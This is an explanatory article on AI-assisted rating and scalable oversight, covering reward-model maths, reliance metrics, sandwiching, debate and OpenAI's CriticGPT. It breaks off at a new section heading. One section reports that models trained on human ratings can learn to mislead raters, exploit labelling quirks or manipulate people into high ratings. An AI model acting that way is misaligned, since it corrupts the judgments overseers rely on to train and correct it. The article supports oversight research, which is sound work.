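# AI-assisted rating: how AI tools help human raters label and judge model outputs, and where they mislead them

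## What is AI-assisted rating, and why do raters need help?

AI-assisted rating is the practice of giving human raters an AI tool while they label data or judge the outputs of AI models. Companies and research groups recruit these raters, paid or unpaid, and papers also call them annotators, labelers, contractors or evaluators. The tool, called the assistant from here on, may point out an error, fetch evidence, propose a label or break the task into smaller parts, but the rater still gives the final judgment. Developers use such judgments to train and evaluate AI models, so an error that raters regularly miss can affect a model's behaviour or its published score.

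### One rating, from the screen to its use

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check single sentences from answers that the company's Gemini chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical item, a user asks why some lakes are green, the chatbot attributes the color to algal blooms that feed on phosphorus and nitrogen, and the sentence to check is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The rater searches the web and then marks the sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. The rater can also indicate that the sentence contains nothing to verify, or give up. The rater also records their confidence on a four-point scale. Unassisted raters checked about 25 sentences an hour. Raters with an assistant saw the same screen plus a box containing an AI-written fact-check and a warning that it could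 mislead them.

This is a labelling task. Other tasks ask for a score (how helpful is this answer, from 1 to 7?), a preference between two responses, a ranking of several, a highlight over the words that are wrong, or a critique (a written comment that points out a specific flaw). For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time because this was quicker than collecting comparisons one by one, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The formats differ in how much of the rater's thinking they record, and a critique records the reason for a judgment as well as the judgment itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a choice between two responses carries at most about one bit of information,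 however long the rater spent on it.

Ratings can play several roles within one project. For the Gemini study, raters specially trained in fact-checking judged every sentence three times, and the majority answer became the reference label, which researchers treat as correct when they measure accuracy. A different pool of people wrote example fact-checks and compared pairs of fact-checks, and the team used this material to train its assistant. The team then recruited the experimental subjects on Prolific, a platform for online studies. The reference labels in such a study are therefore also ratings, made by people with better preparation than the subjects.

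The same is true of many benchmarks, which use human labels as the answer key. Other evaluations report the ratings themselves, such as the share of responses that raters called accurate or how often they preferred one model to another. A model loses a point for a correct answer when the rater's label in the answer key is wrong, and a mistake that many raters share can make the worse model look better.

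### How preferences train a model

Training on preferences usually goes through a second model. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced a programmed reward with a person who compared short segments of an agent's behaviour. Developers of language models took over the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The standard way to connect that number to raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes, in slightly different notation, as

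$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are two responses, $r$ is the reward model's score, and the left side is the predicted probability that a rater prefers $A$. Suppose $A$ scores 1.5 and $B$ scores 0.5. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters choose $A$ 73% of the time. If the rater chooses $A$, the training loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the rater chooses $B$, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and the training step adjusts the two scores more strongly towards the rater's choice. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction.

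The formula does not include whether $A$ is correct. If seven in ten raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the best-fitting gap for that pair alone is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ in favour of the wrong answer. Adding a thousand raters who prefer it at the same rate would not change the gap. More data makes the estimate of raters' preferences less noisy, but it does not correct mistaken preferences.

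The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs, so the raters' errors affect it directly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons, and adds that the data don't fully determine its scores for responses unlike those that raters saw.

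### Why unaided raters get it wrong

Raters work under time pressure and with ambiguous instructions, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that they may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Shah and colleagues suggest that a rater who lacks the energy or skill to assess the content may assume that longer answers are better. Raters may also favour answers that agree with their own beliefs.

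Even rested and conscientious raters would need help, because some outputs are hard to judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists work that people struggle to evaluate directly: machine code, a corporate network, a folded protein, and a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem show up late. Length alone can make evaluation hard, since grading an AI-written novel requires reading it. A flaw in an otherwise good answer may also be too subtle to notice.

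Raters make mistakes even on much simpler tasks, such as checking one sentence about algae. In the Gemini study, Prolific raters working alone matched the reference label only 75.1% of the time. The recruiters had screened them for general competence, not fact-checking skill. Taking the majority answer from the several people who rated each sentence raised the figure to 80.6%. Voting cancels errors that raters make independently, so the gain suggests that some of the mistakes were individual slips. The remaining mismatches are a mixture of errors that raters share and, presumably, a few faulty reference labels.

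Errors that raters share are the dangerous ones for training, because a model can learn to cause them. A model rewarded for answers that look right to raters learns to give such answers. These are correct when raters can judge the question, but otherwise they may just sound confident, agree with the user, or contain mistakes where nobody checks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already warned that its models had an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process, and Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, feared that a system trained to maximise user satisfaction might keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. Later experiments tested for this directly and found models that had learned to mislead raters.

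Training on human ratings can fail because the reward model misrepresents the rater's judgment or because the rater misjudges the output. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari example of the first failure, in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned ever higher predicted scores while its real game score collapsed. Fresh ratings during training can repair that, since a person watching the screen sees that the agent is playing badly. When the rater misjudges the output, however, fresh ratings repeat the mistake. AI assistance is an attempt to address this second failure.

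### The idea, and what has to be true for it to work

Shah and colleagues illustrate the idea with a contract of several thousand pages, written by an AI system. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client wanted. A second AI system, trained to find flaws, could direct the lawyer to a few lines and explain what is wrong with them. The lawyer would still read those lines and make the judgment, but the AI system would have done the slow work of searching.

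The plan assumes that checking a critique or a piece of evidence is easier than checking the whole output. This extends an older assumption, stated by Leike and colleagues, that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They note that judging a bare yes or no is an exception, because it is as hard as working out the answer, but that evaluation becomes easier again when the answer comes with an explanation. Similarly, if an assistant only labels a sentence "inaccurate", checking that label is no easier for the rater than checking the sentence itself.

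A second weakness is that the assistant can miss flaws. Raters can mark an output down once they confirm a single real flaw, but an empty list of flaws is much weaker evidence, because they would have to search the whole output to know that the list is complete. Leike and colleagues see the same danger when people split an evaluation into parts, because if no part covers some aspect of the result, the next model may optimise that aspect in an arbitrary direction. Some good answers may also rest on statistical patterns that nobody can explain briefly, which Shah and colleagues list as an open problem. A critique can also be persuasive but wrong. Researchers therefore need to measure how far the assumption holds for each task and each assistant.

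### From the proposals of 2018 to interface design

Three proposals from 2018 shaped the idea, including debate and iterated amplification. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts by sorting tasks by difficulty. Humans can demonstrate some tasks and can only judge others. For harder tasks, they need someone to point out the flaws, and those objections can have flaws of their own. The paper proposes having two AI systems argue before a human judge, on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined result, which should be somewhat better than anything it could produce alone, and the cycle repeats.

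Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, is the closest precursor to today's rating assistants. Developers train a first agent on ordinary human feedback, use it to help people evaluate a second, more capable agent, and repeat the process with further agents. To help people judge an AI-written novel, the helper would summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, which are all simpler tasks than writing a novel. Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes by one helper would lead to larger ones in later agents.

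None of the three tested a human rater. The judge in the debate experiment was an image classifier that received six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debating agents chose the pixels. The amplification experiments used five toy problems and a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. These experiments showed that the training schemes could run, but not whether people can follow, check and resist an assistant. Experiments with people reading model-written critiques came some years later.

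By then the field was called scalable oversight. Since 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind have preferred the term "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean able to handle a very large number of items. Shah and colleagues set a strict goal that human feedback on an output should be as good as if the human understood all the AI system's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect on the decision. Most of their planned work is on debate, with much attention to its theory. They also treat the design of assistance as a problem in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use software. They warn that if raters were "spoon-fed" the answer with a persuasive explanation, they might always defer, and the benefit of having a human there could be lost. Researchers use the term "over-reliance" for following the assistant when it is wrong, and so doing worse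 than without it.

In practice, this means deciding what to show raters on the screen. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on the Google DeepMind team's fact-checking assistant, Bridgers (2024) discussed several of these decisions: whether to display the assistant's verdict, whether to show every search result or only the evidence the assistant cited, and whether to present arguments for opposite verdicts side by side. The same model can be used with any of these designs.

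An AI model can also rate outputs without a human rater. In the Gemini study, the fact-checking model served both as an assistant and as an AI rater, a system that issues the rating itself. To get each AI rating, the team sampled the model 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. They measured confidence as the share of the remaining samples that agreed with the majority. This made it possible to route sentences by confidence, which Jain and colleagues call hybridization. The AI rating stands where confidence is high, and humans rate the other sentences, with or without an assistant. A figure for "humans plus AI" can therefore describe a person rating with an AI system's notes, or humans and an AI system rating different sentences without seeing each other's work, and the two arrangements can fail for different reasons. Developers still use human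 judgments to train and check AI raters, even where those raters take over the routine work.

The forms of assistance that the following sections examine differ mainly in how much of the judgment they leave to the rater.

| Form of assistance | What the rater receives | What the rater still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | A comment naming a specific flaw | Whether the flaw is real, and whether there are others |
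| Evidence | Search results and quotations from sources | Whether the sources are sound and settle the question |
| Reasoning or verdict | The assistant's argument or proposed rating, sometimes with a confidence level | Whether to believe it |
| Opposing arguments | A case for each of two contrary ratings | Which case holds up |
| Smaller questions or checklists | The task in separate parts | Each part, and whether the parts cover the whole |
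| Pre-filled label | A label already entered in the form | Whether to accept or correct it |
| Tools for long or expert work | Summaries, highlighted passages or test results | What the selection means for the whole output |

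## How can anyone tell whether assistance helps?

The simplest test gives an assistant to some raters, leaves others to work alone, and compares their average accuracy. An invented example shows why that average is not enough. Suppose raters working alone get 75% of items right, and do equally well on the items that the assistant gets right and on those it gets wrong. The assistant itself is right on 80% of items. Raters who use it score 90% where it is right and 40% where it is wrong, so overall they score

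$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 80\%$$

That is five points better than before, and reporting only the average would make the assistant look like a success. But the developer could have had the same 80% by using the assistant's own labels and paying no raters. Assisted raters also make more mistakes than unaided raters on the items that the assistant gets wrong, even though they make fewer overall. In every 1,000 items, the assistant gets 200 wrong, and on those 200 unaided raters made 50 mistakes while assisted raters make 120.

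### The break-even point

Let $p$ be the share of items on which the assistant is right, $G$ the gain in raters' accuracy on those items, and $L$ the loss on the rest. Assistance changes overall accuracy by

$$pG - (1-p)L$$

which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

In the invented example, $G$ is 15 points (from 75% to 90%) and $L$ is 35 (from 75% to 40%), so the assistant must be right on more than 35/50, or 70%, of items to improve accuracy. If the same team moved to harder material where the assistant was right only 65% of the time, and the raters behaved as before, their accuracy would drop to 72.5%, below the 75% they reach without it.

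Raters working alone are usually less accurate on items the AI gets wrong than on items it gets right, because what confuses an AI system often confuses people too. Jain and colleagues therefore measured the two baselines separately, on the sentences where their fact-checking model was least confident. Raters working alone scored 71.3% where the model's verdict was right and 61.5% where it was wrong. Raters who saw the model's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, scored 79.3% and 64.0%. The 64.0% shows no loss against the 61.5% baseline, though it would have looked like harm against a single unaided average for all these sentences. Because this assistance caused no loss, it has no break-even point to clear. Some other versions of the assistant helped more where the model was right but lowered accuracy where it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out in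 the average.

This split also lets researchers measure over-reliance as the drop in raters' accuracy below their unaided baseline on items where the assistant is wrong. Under-reliance is the opposite fault, where raters still give a wrong rating when the assistant is right. Jain and colleagues point out that sorting items by the assistant's final verdict is imperfect, because a wrong verdict can come with accurate quotations, and a rater who uses those has not been misled.

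### Following a judgment before and after advice

A comparison between groups cannot show whether a particular rater gave up a right answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had each person judge every item twice, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice. They looked at cases where the first judgment and the advice differed, and defined two shares, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

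$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first judgments corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first judgments followed by right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first judgments kept after wrong advice}}{\text{all right first judgments followed by wrong advice}}$$

Someone who copies every suggestion has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and someone who ignores every suggestion has the reverse. Either number can therefore be perfect for a person who has stopped thinking about the advice, so the two are informative only together.

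Here is the invented example again, as 1,000 items with two possible labels. It assumes that raters never change an answer the assistant confirms.

| Assistant | Rater's first judgment | Items | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 600 | 600 |
| Right | Wrong | 200 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 150 | 80 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 0 |

RAIR is 120/200, or 60%, and RSR is 80/150, or about 53%. The table also shows why raters only tie with the assistant: they correct 80 of its errors but reject its advice on 80 items that it got right. To beat the assistant alone, they would have to correct its errors more often than they reject its correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues give this as the condition for complementarity, meaning that a human and an AI system together are more accurate than either alone. But the condition only ensures that raters beat the AI. To beat their own unaided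 accuracy, they must also change more of their first judgments from wrong to right than from right to wrong, which they do here by 120 to 70.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 participants, recruited on Prolific, to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake with advice from a conventional text classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on only half. Participants who saw only the advice corrected 29.6% of their wrong first judgments when the advice was right, and kept 71.9% of their right ones when it was wrong. Their accuracy went from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it, so they did better than the classifier's 50% on these reviews but no better than they had alone. A second group also saw which words had influenced the classifier. They corrected more of their wrong judgments after right advice (38.9%, a difference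 at the edge of statistical significance) and kept 69.5% of their right ones after wrong advice, which was not significantly different from the first group.

Since the researchers fixed the classifier's accuracy at 50%, the overall scores do not predict how well people would do with the classifier at its usual 86% accuracy. The two shares transfer better, though people who see fewer errors may well check the advice less. Asking people for a judgment before they see the advice also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues note that this can make people hold on to their own answer, which may explain part of the low RAIR. They also note that many real tools show the advice straight away, and they regard the measures as an approximation of real behaviour.

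Studies of explanations show why both numbers matter. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with giving no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, with an interval of 0.3% to 32.9% for the rise and 1.0% to 24.6% for the fall, but the pattern is what one would expect if examples simply made the advice more convincing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a small overall gain from explanations, of 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points depending on how the experiment presented the advice. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people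 tell right advice from wrong.

Studies of how people rely on AI advice use different terms for the same outcome, so readers who compare them have to check the definitions each time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, shows that when a person rejects correct advice and keeps their own wrong answer, different schemes call this "under-reliance", "incorrect self-reliance" or "detrimental self-reliance". The review finds limited research on whether these schemes are valid across domains.

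Evaluators can also ask how well a team could have done. In the invented example, a rater who always knew whether to trust their own judgment or the AI's would get 950 of the 1,000 items right. Nobody can count on knowing that, so *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets a more realistic ceiling, the accuracy of optimally combining the information in the person's own prediction and the AI's recommendation. If that ceiling is barely above the accuracy of the better of the two alone, even perfect reliance would gain little.

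### Where the right answers come from

All of this requires someone to know the right answer, but raters need help because the answer is hard to establish. The obvious solution is to ask people with more skill or time. In the Gemini study, for example, each reference label came from three trained fact-checkers. Jain and colleagues also dropped every sentence that even one of the three thought needed no checking. This makes the reference labels more reliable, but the remaining sentences are presumably easier than those raters see in ordinary work.

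Another solution is for researchers to plant an error in an output, so they know where at least one flaw is, although the output may contain others. Developers use the same method on a larger scale when they plant bugs in code to train critics. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents datasets of both kinds, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question comes with long worked solutions that experts approved or marked as flawed, usually with a note identifying the error. In the medical set, the flaws are mistakes that language models made on questions chosen to elicit errors. Experts wrote the flawed science solutions, and models produced the flawed mathematical ones. The experts also removed ambiguous items, which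 reduced the medical set from 319 to 222.

The notes make it possible to check whether someone who rejects a solution has found the real problem. A rater can mark a flawed answer as wrong because of a harmless phrase and still get full credit for accuracy. Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed science solutions from correct ones, but worse at naming the flaw. They tested models working alone, but a study of assisted raters could use the same two scores to check whether a critique had led raters to the actual flaw or had just made them more suspicious.

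Even experts sometimes disagree about what the flaw is. One part of the programming set contains arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misdescribe what is wrong with it. Human experts' descriptions of the problem matched the reference in only 26.4% of these cases, and the best model's in 40.1%. Recchia and colleagues suspect that some of these items are inherently ambiguous. On the medical set, a single clinician identified the reference error in 34.4% of flawed solutions, compared with 80.4% for the best model, though the researchers note that several clinicians working together might have done better. An AI model judged whether two descriptions of an error matched, so its biases may also have affected these scores. When a model is more accurate than the experts who wrote the answer key, its correct answers can be marked wrong.

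### Why agreement between raters can mislead

Because reference labels are expensive, many projects instead report how often raters agree with one another. Agreement is some evidence of quality when raters work independently, but raters who have all seen the same AI suggestion may agree only because they followed it.

Suppose two raters in the invented example choose between two labels, and their mistakes are independent apart from the assistant's influence. Working alone at 75% accuracy, they agree on $0.75^2 + 0.25^2$, or 62.5%, of items. They then use the assistant on the harder material, where it is right 65% of the time. Each rater labels 90% of items correctly when the assistant is right and 40% when it is wrong, so they agree on 82% of the first group ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$) and 52% of the second ($0.4^2 + 0.6^2$), or about 71.5% overall. Agreement rises by nine points while accuracy falls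 from 75% to 72.5%.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, warn that studies reporting high-quality labels from pre-filling have often measured quality by agreement, and so may overestimate it. They cite earlier work in which errors were more systematic after pre-filling than when people labelled from scratch. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five people labelled each quotation in a task where labels are partly a matter of judgment. All five were significantly more likely to agree when the interface had already filled in GPT-4's suggestions. Their agreement is therefore no longer independent evidence that the labels are right, even if the labels are correct.

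The same influence can bias the reference labels used to measure accuracy. Linguists often build grammatical datasets by having people correct the output of a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, found that the parser's output biased annotators towards its analysis. The corrected labels were worse than labels people made without the parser, and they made the parser look more accurate than it was. Reference labels therefore have to come from people who have not seen the output of the assistant being tested. A majority vote does not fix the problem if most of the voters followed the same wrong suggestion.

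### Sandwiching: non-experts, a model and experts

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, which tests whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than an ordinary person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts judge the results only at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. Everyone would be in their position with a more capable system, but in the experiment experts can still check the results.

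Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so the answer key took the place of the experts. Non-experts could question the model, a now-obsolete 52-billion-parameter chatbot, in a chat window but could not retrain it. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Participants had five minutes for the QuALITY task, though reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes.

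| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY with time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Participants alone, majority vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, majority vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

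On both tasks, people with the model beat both people alone and the model alone, which is called complementarity. The apparent size of the benefit depends on the comparison. On MMLU, assisted participants scored 18 points higher than the model with a plain prompt, but only 10 points higher than the same model when the researchers had it reason step by step 20 times and selected the best attempt. Using only the weaker baseline would have nearly doubled the human's apparent contribution. Pooling unaided participants' answers, with more weight on confident ones, was enough to match the model's best result on MMLU, so a vote among assisted participants has to be compared with a vote among unaided ones.

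Bowman and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. Only five people worked on each task, and the results exclude one from each group. Those two had scored 84% and 89% unaided, too high for the non-experts the design needs, but excluding them also made it harder to see cases where assistance fails. Participants learned the right answer after every question, which people supervising a more knowledgeable system could not expect. Their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80% with the model, and even near-certain group answers were right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted plausible-sounding false claims because they could not check them.

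Having participants finish all the assisted questions before starting the unaided ones was a sensible precaution, because any skill they picked up would have made the assistance look less useful, not more. Practice can matter a great deal. In the Gemini study, unaided raters' average accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one. Comparing later assisted ratings with the first baseline would have credited the assistant with what the raters had learned, so a new unaided baseline was needed, and Jain and colleagues ran one alongside the assisted conditions.

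Sandwiching works only while experts outperform the model, and that condition is becoming harder to meet. Recchia and colleagues found that the best models they tested, from 2024 and 2025, matched or outperformed individual experts on several of their datasets. To keep the design usable, they suggest giving a weaker language model the role of the non-expert. This makes experiments cheaper, but a weaker model does not get tired or hurry to finish a paid task, so its results may be weak evidence of how far human raters would defer to the same assistant.

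## Do model-written critiques help raters find errors?

OpenAI ran the first large test of critiques with human raters. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to find flaws in summaries that each covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one training example, the summary says the story is set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique says it should mention that the setting is a video game. The model that assisted the raters was a GPT-3-style language model trained on human-written critiques. It also wrote some of the summaries.

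For each question, the team collected three summaries: one from the model, one from a person doing the task honestly, and one in which the same person deliberately hid a flaw. Six raters who had not seen the text before then looked for flaws. Each summary went to two of them, one with assistance and one without. Raters with assistance saw up to eight model-written critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. They could click a critique to copy it into their form and then edit it.

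Assisted raters submitted about 50% more critiques in hardly any more time. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but they also reported more major and critical ones. Raters working alone found a flaw in 54% of model-written summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With assistance, they found a flaw in 78% and the average rating fell to 4.9.

Raters who accepted whatever the model suggested could have produced the same figures. Assisted raters edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used, and they used about as many as unassisted raters found by themselves. The misleading summaries help test this, because their writers knew which flaw they had planted. Raters found that flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without. The writers also judged whether the other critiques were valid, and the valid share was 71% with assistance and 73% without. Raters were therefore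 about as selective with assistance as without, but they submitted more critiques, both good and bad. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

Saunders and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. People needed at most about ten minutes for the task, so there was little time to save, and the team had no objective standard for a good summary or a good critique. Two raters comparing the same pair of critiques agreed only about 75% of the time. People's critiques were still much more helpful than the model's, so this assistant was useful mainly because its critiques raised different points from the rater's own.

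### Flaws that a model can detect but not explain

An assistant can only help with flaws it can put into words. The OpenAI model had also learned to judge, yes or no, whether a summary contained any flaw, so researchers could compare what it could detect with what it could explain.

Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries that a model wrote for the same question. One method used the model's yes-or-no judgment and kept the summary it rated less likely to be flawed. The other had the model critique each summary, asked people whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were, and kept the summary that did better on those ratings. The paper calls the difference between the two methods' results the gap between discrimination and critique. If the yes-or-no judgment picks better summaries, the model has information about quality that its critiques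 leave out.

On summaries, the models' yes-or-no judgments picked better answers than their critiques did, and this gap stayed about the same from the weakest of the five models to the strongest. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their yes-or-no judgments improved too. The yes-or-no judgments also did better on logic puzzles, while the critiques did better on sums with six-digit numbers and on reading-comprehension questions. A critique of a sum can name the wrong digit, which a person can check at once.

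Part of the gap may come from the model judging summaries by their style. It might recognise a writer whose summaries are often poor and mark a summary down for that reason, which would make its judgment more accurate without it knowing of a specific flaw to show the rater. Later work at OpenAI found cases where a critic named a bug that a classifier had missed. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise code with a planted bug, and looked at the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. A critic named the planted bug in about 54% of them.

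### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

That later work moved from summaries to computer code, where it is easier to tell whether a flaw is real. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique Python code. The code came from answers in ChatGPT's training pipeline. The raters came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

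To train CriticGPT, OpenAI first had raters edit subtle bugs into answers written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a colleague's work. To keep the bugs difficult, raters ran an existing critic on the edited code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The team replaced the critic twice during data collection, so raters checked later bugs against an early version of CriticGPT.

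The same rater then compared four critiques of the edited code, three from models and one based on the rater's own description of the bug. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it named the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it included a nitpick (a trivial complaint) or a nonexistent problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall compared with the others. Judging critiques was much easier when raters knew where at least one bug was. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug for reference, and agreed more when they had one. Critic models trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

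The team then trained the critic with standard RLHF, using a reward model fitted to the raters' overall rankings. By a rough extrapolation, ordinary ChatGPT training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many planted bugs as the critic did.

A search procedure at the time of use chooses the final critique. CriticGPT's comments each start with a quotation from the code, which the paper calls a highlight. The procedure forces the model to begin a quotation and samples four continuations, keeps the two with the highest reward scores, forces another quotation in each, and carries on for four rounds. This produces 28 candidate critiques of different lengths, and the procedure picks the one with the highest value of

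$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of highlights}$$

The paper's length modifier, $\lambda$, sets how much each comment adds to a critique's total score. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.2 and one with five comments scores 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the totals are 1.4 and 1.2, so the rater gets the short critique. With $\lambda = 0.2$, they are 1.6 and 1.7, so the rater gets the long one. OpenAI could therefore make the critic write more or fewer comments without retraining it. At the setting the paper uses for most results, critiques had four highlights on average.

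### More real bugs, more invented ones

A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include something false. One of the paper's examples shows both effects. ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir", and its code checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT correctly flagged this as insecure, because a directory with a similar name would pass the check. It also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, and listed the printed error message as a possible leak of internal details. McAleese and colleagues say it overstated the severity of these other issues.

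The trade-off is between precision, the share of a critic's claims that are true, and recall, the share of real flaws that it reports. Raising $\lambda$ increases recall but lowers precision. The right setting depends on how false claims affect the rater, and McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which balance would be best for collecting training data. To find out, they would have had to repeat the whole data collection at each setting, which was too expensive.

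The CriticGPT study compared critiques written by models, by raters alone, and by raters working with a model. Raters working alone could run the code and took a median of about fifty minutes to write a critique. Raters working with CriticGPT got a form that already contained its comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Other raters then judged the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

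On naturally occurring bugs, teams of raters and CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than raters alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT alone. The teams made fewer false or trivial claims than CriticGPT, but more than raters alone. At the same rate of such claims, the teams were more thorough than CriticGPT at any length setting, so the raters helped mainly by removing bad comments. Judges preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted raters 60.4% of the time, no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's (62.8%).

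McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the raters' disadvantage against the critic to three causes, in order of importance: the raters made fewer comments, they sometimes did not know the Python library in question, and some of the bugs were hard. The researchers think that some people could surely outperform the models of the time.

The experiment has limits that matter when applying its results to current work. The answers were short pieces of code in a single file, while today's coding agents change large projects. A complicated bug can be spread over many lines, which makes it hard to quote and explain, and the experiment did not cover such cases. The planted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than those raters had caught in ordinary work. From training on them, the critic learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. CriticGPT made fewer false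 claims than ChatGPT did when prompted to write critiques, but its rate was still "quite high" by the paper's own account.

### From better critiques to better ratings

Finding more bugs helps an AI developer only if the ratings also improve. Two further experiments at OpenAI address more directly whether ratings improve.

In one experiment, a version of CriticGPT without the search procedure critiqued ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate replication without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that a first rater had called flawless.

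The 24% group contained only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, so the fourfold gap between 24% and 6% may overstate how much critiques help. Suppose the critic had reported problems in a quarter of all the flawless answers. Then 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total, the same share that people found on a second look without a critique. The critic would still have saved work by showing people which answers to recheck, but it would not have led to more corrections overall. The people whose verdicts make up the 24% had also read a critique first, and a false one may have persuaded some of them. The experiment is better evidence that critics can pick which answers to recheck than that they make the rechecking more accurate.

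In the other experiment, raters saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. They had twenty minutes to decide which was correct, without running the code. An early critic supplied one critique of each solution, but this did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they had generated many solutions to find pairs that people could not easily tell apart, but only one critique of each. The test was small and used a weaker critic, but unlike the bug-finding experiments, it scored the raters' final judgment against the known correct answer.

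### Independent tests with developers and raters

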